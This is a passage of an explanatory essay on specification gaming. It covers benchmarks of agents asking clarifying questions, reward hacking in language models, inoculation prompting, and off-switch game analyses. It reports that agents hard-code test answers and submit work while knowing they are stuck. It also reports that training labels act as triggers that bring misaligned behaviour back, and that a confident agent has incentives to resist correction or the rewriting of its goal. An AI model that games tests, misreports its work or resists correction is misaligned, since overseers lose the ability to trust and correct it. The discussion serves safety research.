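| Red upside down on the table | h | 0 | 0 |
| Red propped against blue | h/2 | h/2 | 0 |
| Blue upside down, red upright beside it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two exploits are invented, but the formulas allow them. The second amendment created one, because flipping the blue brick earned nothing before that change.

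A third amendment could require the blue brick to be upright and the red one to be directly above it. That comes close to describing a stack, but it rewards only the finished result, and Popov and colleagues' arm learned nothing useful from a reward like that. If the designers add smaller rewards for reaching and grasping, each is a new proxy that the arm might satisfy in an unintended way, as it did with the original grasping reward.

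Amending the specification fixes one gap at a time, and only gaps that somebody has noticed. The arm also has to train again after each change. But an amendment stays in the text and applies to every later run, whereas an answer to an agent's question may help only once. If a user tells an agent that "the old branch" means the one from March, another agent may ask the same question next month unless somebody has written the answer down.

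### What would an answer be worth?

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if somebody answered their questions. They took 48 tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of its constraints.

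Whenever an agent asked a question, the researchers left it unanswered and replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If agents ask a question in 30% of runs, all of those runs fail, and agents succeed on the complete version 80% of the time, the estimated success rate rises by 24 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it assumes that any question would get an answer that supplies everything missing.

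| What was unclear | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to agents' questions would help most when the goal is missing altogether, but even then they would recover less than half of the lost success. The main obstacle is that agents seldom ask. On the incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs on average, while agents in the other three harnesses asked in only 8.5–10.7%.

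When instructions left out constraints, agents finished the tasks as often as they did with complete instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but they respected the unstated constraints in only 4.7% of runs. Answers to the few questions they asked would have raised compliance to an estimated 9.4%, whereas compliance was 98.7% when the instructions stated the constraints. The agents had followed the literal instructions and met no obstacle that prompted a question. Similarly, agents in UnderSpecBench asked about unclear targets more readily than about danger.

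When a specification is missing a constraint, adding it to the text is far more effective than waiting for the agent to ask. But the user has to think of the constraint first, and the zero success rate is a harsh measure of agents that may have had no way to know about it.

### Finding the right question

An answer also helps only if the agent asked about the information it lacked. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in software engineering and database querying, each with three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing information if the question concerned one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

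The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
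| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark is designed to pass an agent only if it resolves every gap in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and an agent finds each one independently with that probability, it finds all four only 14% of the time. An agent can therefore ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of its tasks. On the software tasks, every model asked about less than 40% of the gaps, and about three quarters of Claude's questions were irrelevant.

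The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so having someone to ask made little difference. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question with probability *q* of hitting a gap is worth asking if

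0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means *q* above 25%. A further reward at the end for the share of gaps found makes it worth asking even less promising questions. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa. The reward is harder to game than one that pays for any request for help, but it needs a list of the gaps. Researchers have such a list because they made the gaps themselves. A company training on its users' real instructions would not.

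### Asking in time

An answer helps less once the agent has built something on the wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from a task and supplying it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had noticed it was missing. The table gives their results for missing goals on two benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (software tool use) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). A task again counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

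| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On MCP-Atlas, the answer had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 90% still beat never learning it by 25 points, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Perhaps code is easier to revise than a chain of tool calls. Each column rests on only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences mean little. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the agents did so badly even with full information that timing made no clear difference.

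Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer. On MCP-Atlas, the agent succeeded 46% of the time when it received this information 10% of the way through the task, 36% when it received it at the midpoint, and 25% when it received it at the end, compared with 33% when it never received it. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring.

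The researchers also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results hold here, those questions came too late to help when the goal was missing.

Agents can't ask everything at the outset, though, because many gaps become visible only once they start exploring. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task descriptions, with no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A reasonable compromise is to confirm the goal first, then explore without changing anything, and ask about the details before the first change that would be hard to reverse.

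### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at agents outside benchmarks. In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude Code made only 13% of those stops to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information such as test results (21%). The rest included requests for passwords or access (12%) and for approval (11%). Some of the choices between approaches presumably also arose because the user hadn't said what they wanted. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary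 questions. The figures also leave out the cases that matter most here, in which the agent should have asked and didn't.

Users also correct agents without being asked. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and newer users in 5%, even though experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without approving each action.

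Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way; in the rest, a question might go unanswered. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, people can undo most mistakes of either kind if they notice them, and stopping to ask matters mainly for a small number of actions. But Claude made these classifications too, and an action that is reversible in principle may be hard to reverse after an agent has built a week's work on it.

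### When training has rewarded the exploit

Amending a specification changes which behaviour is rewarded from then on, but it doesn't by itself remove what the system has already learned. For the Lego arm this is a minor problem, because the habit of flipping bricks affects nothing else and further training can replace it. A language model, however, may generalise from an exploit to behaviour unrelated to the task.

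*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared training runs in which a model learned to exploit its tests with runs in which it never did. Misaligned behaviour on separate evaluations rose clearly around the time a model began to exploit the tests, and the runs without exploits showed no such rise. Repairing the tests at that point would close the loophole, but the model would still behave worse elsewhere.

One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, changes the instruction to fit the reward instead of changing the reward to fit the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, to imitate programs that hard-coded the expected answer to pass the one test provided. In the inoculated version, every training prompt asked for this behavior, for example by telling the model to write code that would pass only the provided test. The researchers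 then removed the instruction and gave the model ordinary programming problems.

The inoculated models wrote more correct programs and hard-coded fewer answers than a model trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they did better than before training, although every program they had imitated was an exploit. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C# code, worked much less well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for two other models, which exploited a loophole in nearly every case while the instruction was present in training and almost never after the researchers removed it.

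The method can also limit how far a bad habit spreads to other behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, one of which consisted of exploits. When they added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The models kept the narrow habit itself, possibly because the line described malice in general and not the exploit. A designer who also wants to remove the exploit would probably have to name it in the training prompt, as Wichers and colleagues did.

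### What the instruction does

In both versions of these experiments the model learns from the same programs, so the difference must come from the accompanying instruction. If the prompt asks for a correct program and the training example is an exploit, the model learns to produce exploits when people ask for correct programs. If the prompt asks for the exploit, the example satisfies both the literal request and the intention behind it, so it no longer counts as specification gaming. Tan and colleagues suggest that an example is less surprising to the model when the prompt explains it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

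The evidence is mixed on whether the model understands that it has permission. Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the line mattered a great deal, which suggests that it does. A line that described code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. Wichers and colleagues found the method more brittle. In an experiment on flattery, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was right became much less effective when that word was changed to "respond".

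*Shallow Beliefs* tried to instil the permission as a general belief by training a model on invented documents that said exploiting tests is compatible with being a good assistant. The model's answers expressed this belief in several kinds of test, even under hostile questioning. The belief did not protect against wider misalignment, but stating the permission in the training prompts did.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. In its experiments, models were taught an invented word for a setting in which bad behaviour was expected. The bad behaviour later returned when a prompt contained the word, often even when the prompt said that the model was not in that setting. A model that had understood the permission should have treated this denial as withdrawing it. The instruction therefore seems to work partly as a label that training associates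 with the behaviour.

With a label of this kind, anyone who uses similar words can still trigger the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data led some of them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculating instruction in training, none did so by default, but the rate was 90% when the researchers put the instruction back. In a related experiment, inoculation lowered misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking prompts raised them again. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), later training on good examples can also remove misalignment from standard evaluations but leave some that the right context brings out. A company that checks its repair only with ordinary prompts may therefore wrongly conclude that it worked.

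### Letting a person stop the system

The repairs so far all assume that the system lets people make them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines when a system would have a reason to do so. In its model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

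Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −30 if not, and that being switched off is worth 0. If the robot is 80% sure that the person wants it, acting at once is worth on average

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch in the person's hands because the person knows something the robot doesn't, not because it has a rule about obedience.

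The advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. In the last column below, the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the person wants the action | Acting at once | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
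| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 80%, the robot should wait for this fallible person, and should still wait if the person were wrong up to 43% of the time. At 99%, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 3% of the time. At 100%, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is certain of the person's wishes and knows the person to be irrational. It adds that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that defers about everything is too inefficient to be useful.

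A robot whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one can become 99% sure of a wrong goal, and it will then treat a person's attempts to stop it as errors. It loses its incentive to accept correction when people most need to correct it. A designer therefore can't rely on the incentive alone and also needs a switch that works whatever the robot has concluded.

A system that pursues a fixed reward function is in the position of the robot in the bottom row. It has nothing to learn about what its objective should be, so it can gain nothing from being stopped or having that objective amended. The Lego arm can't resist correction, so its designers can rewrite the reward whenever they like. A capable agent that pursued its written goal as literally as Bostrom's smile-maker would have a reason to prevent the rewriting, since it would score worse on its current goal if that goal were changed.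 The failure that is easiest to correct in a simple system could therefore become the hardest to correct in a powerful one.
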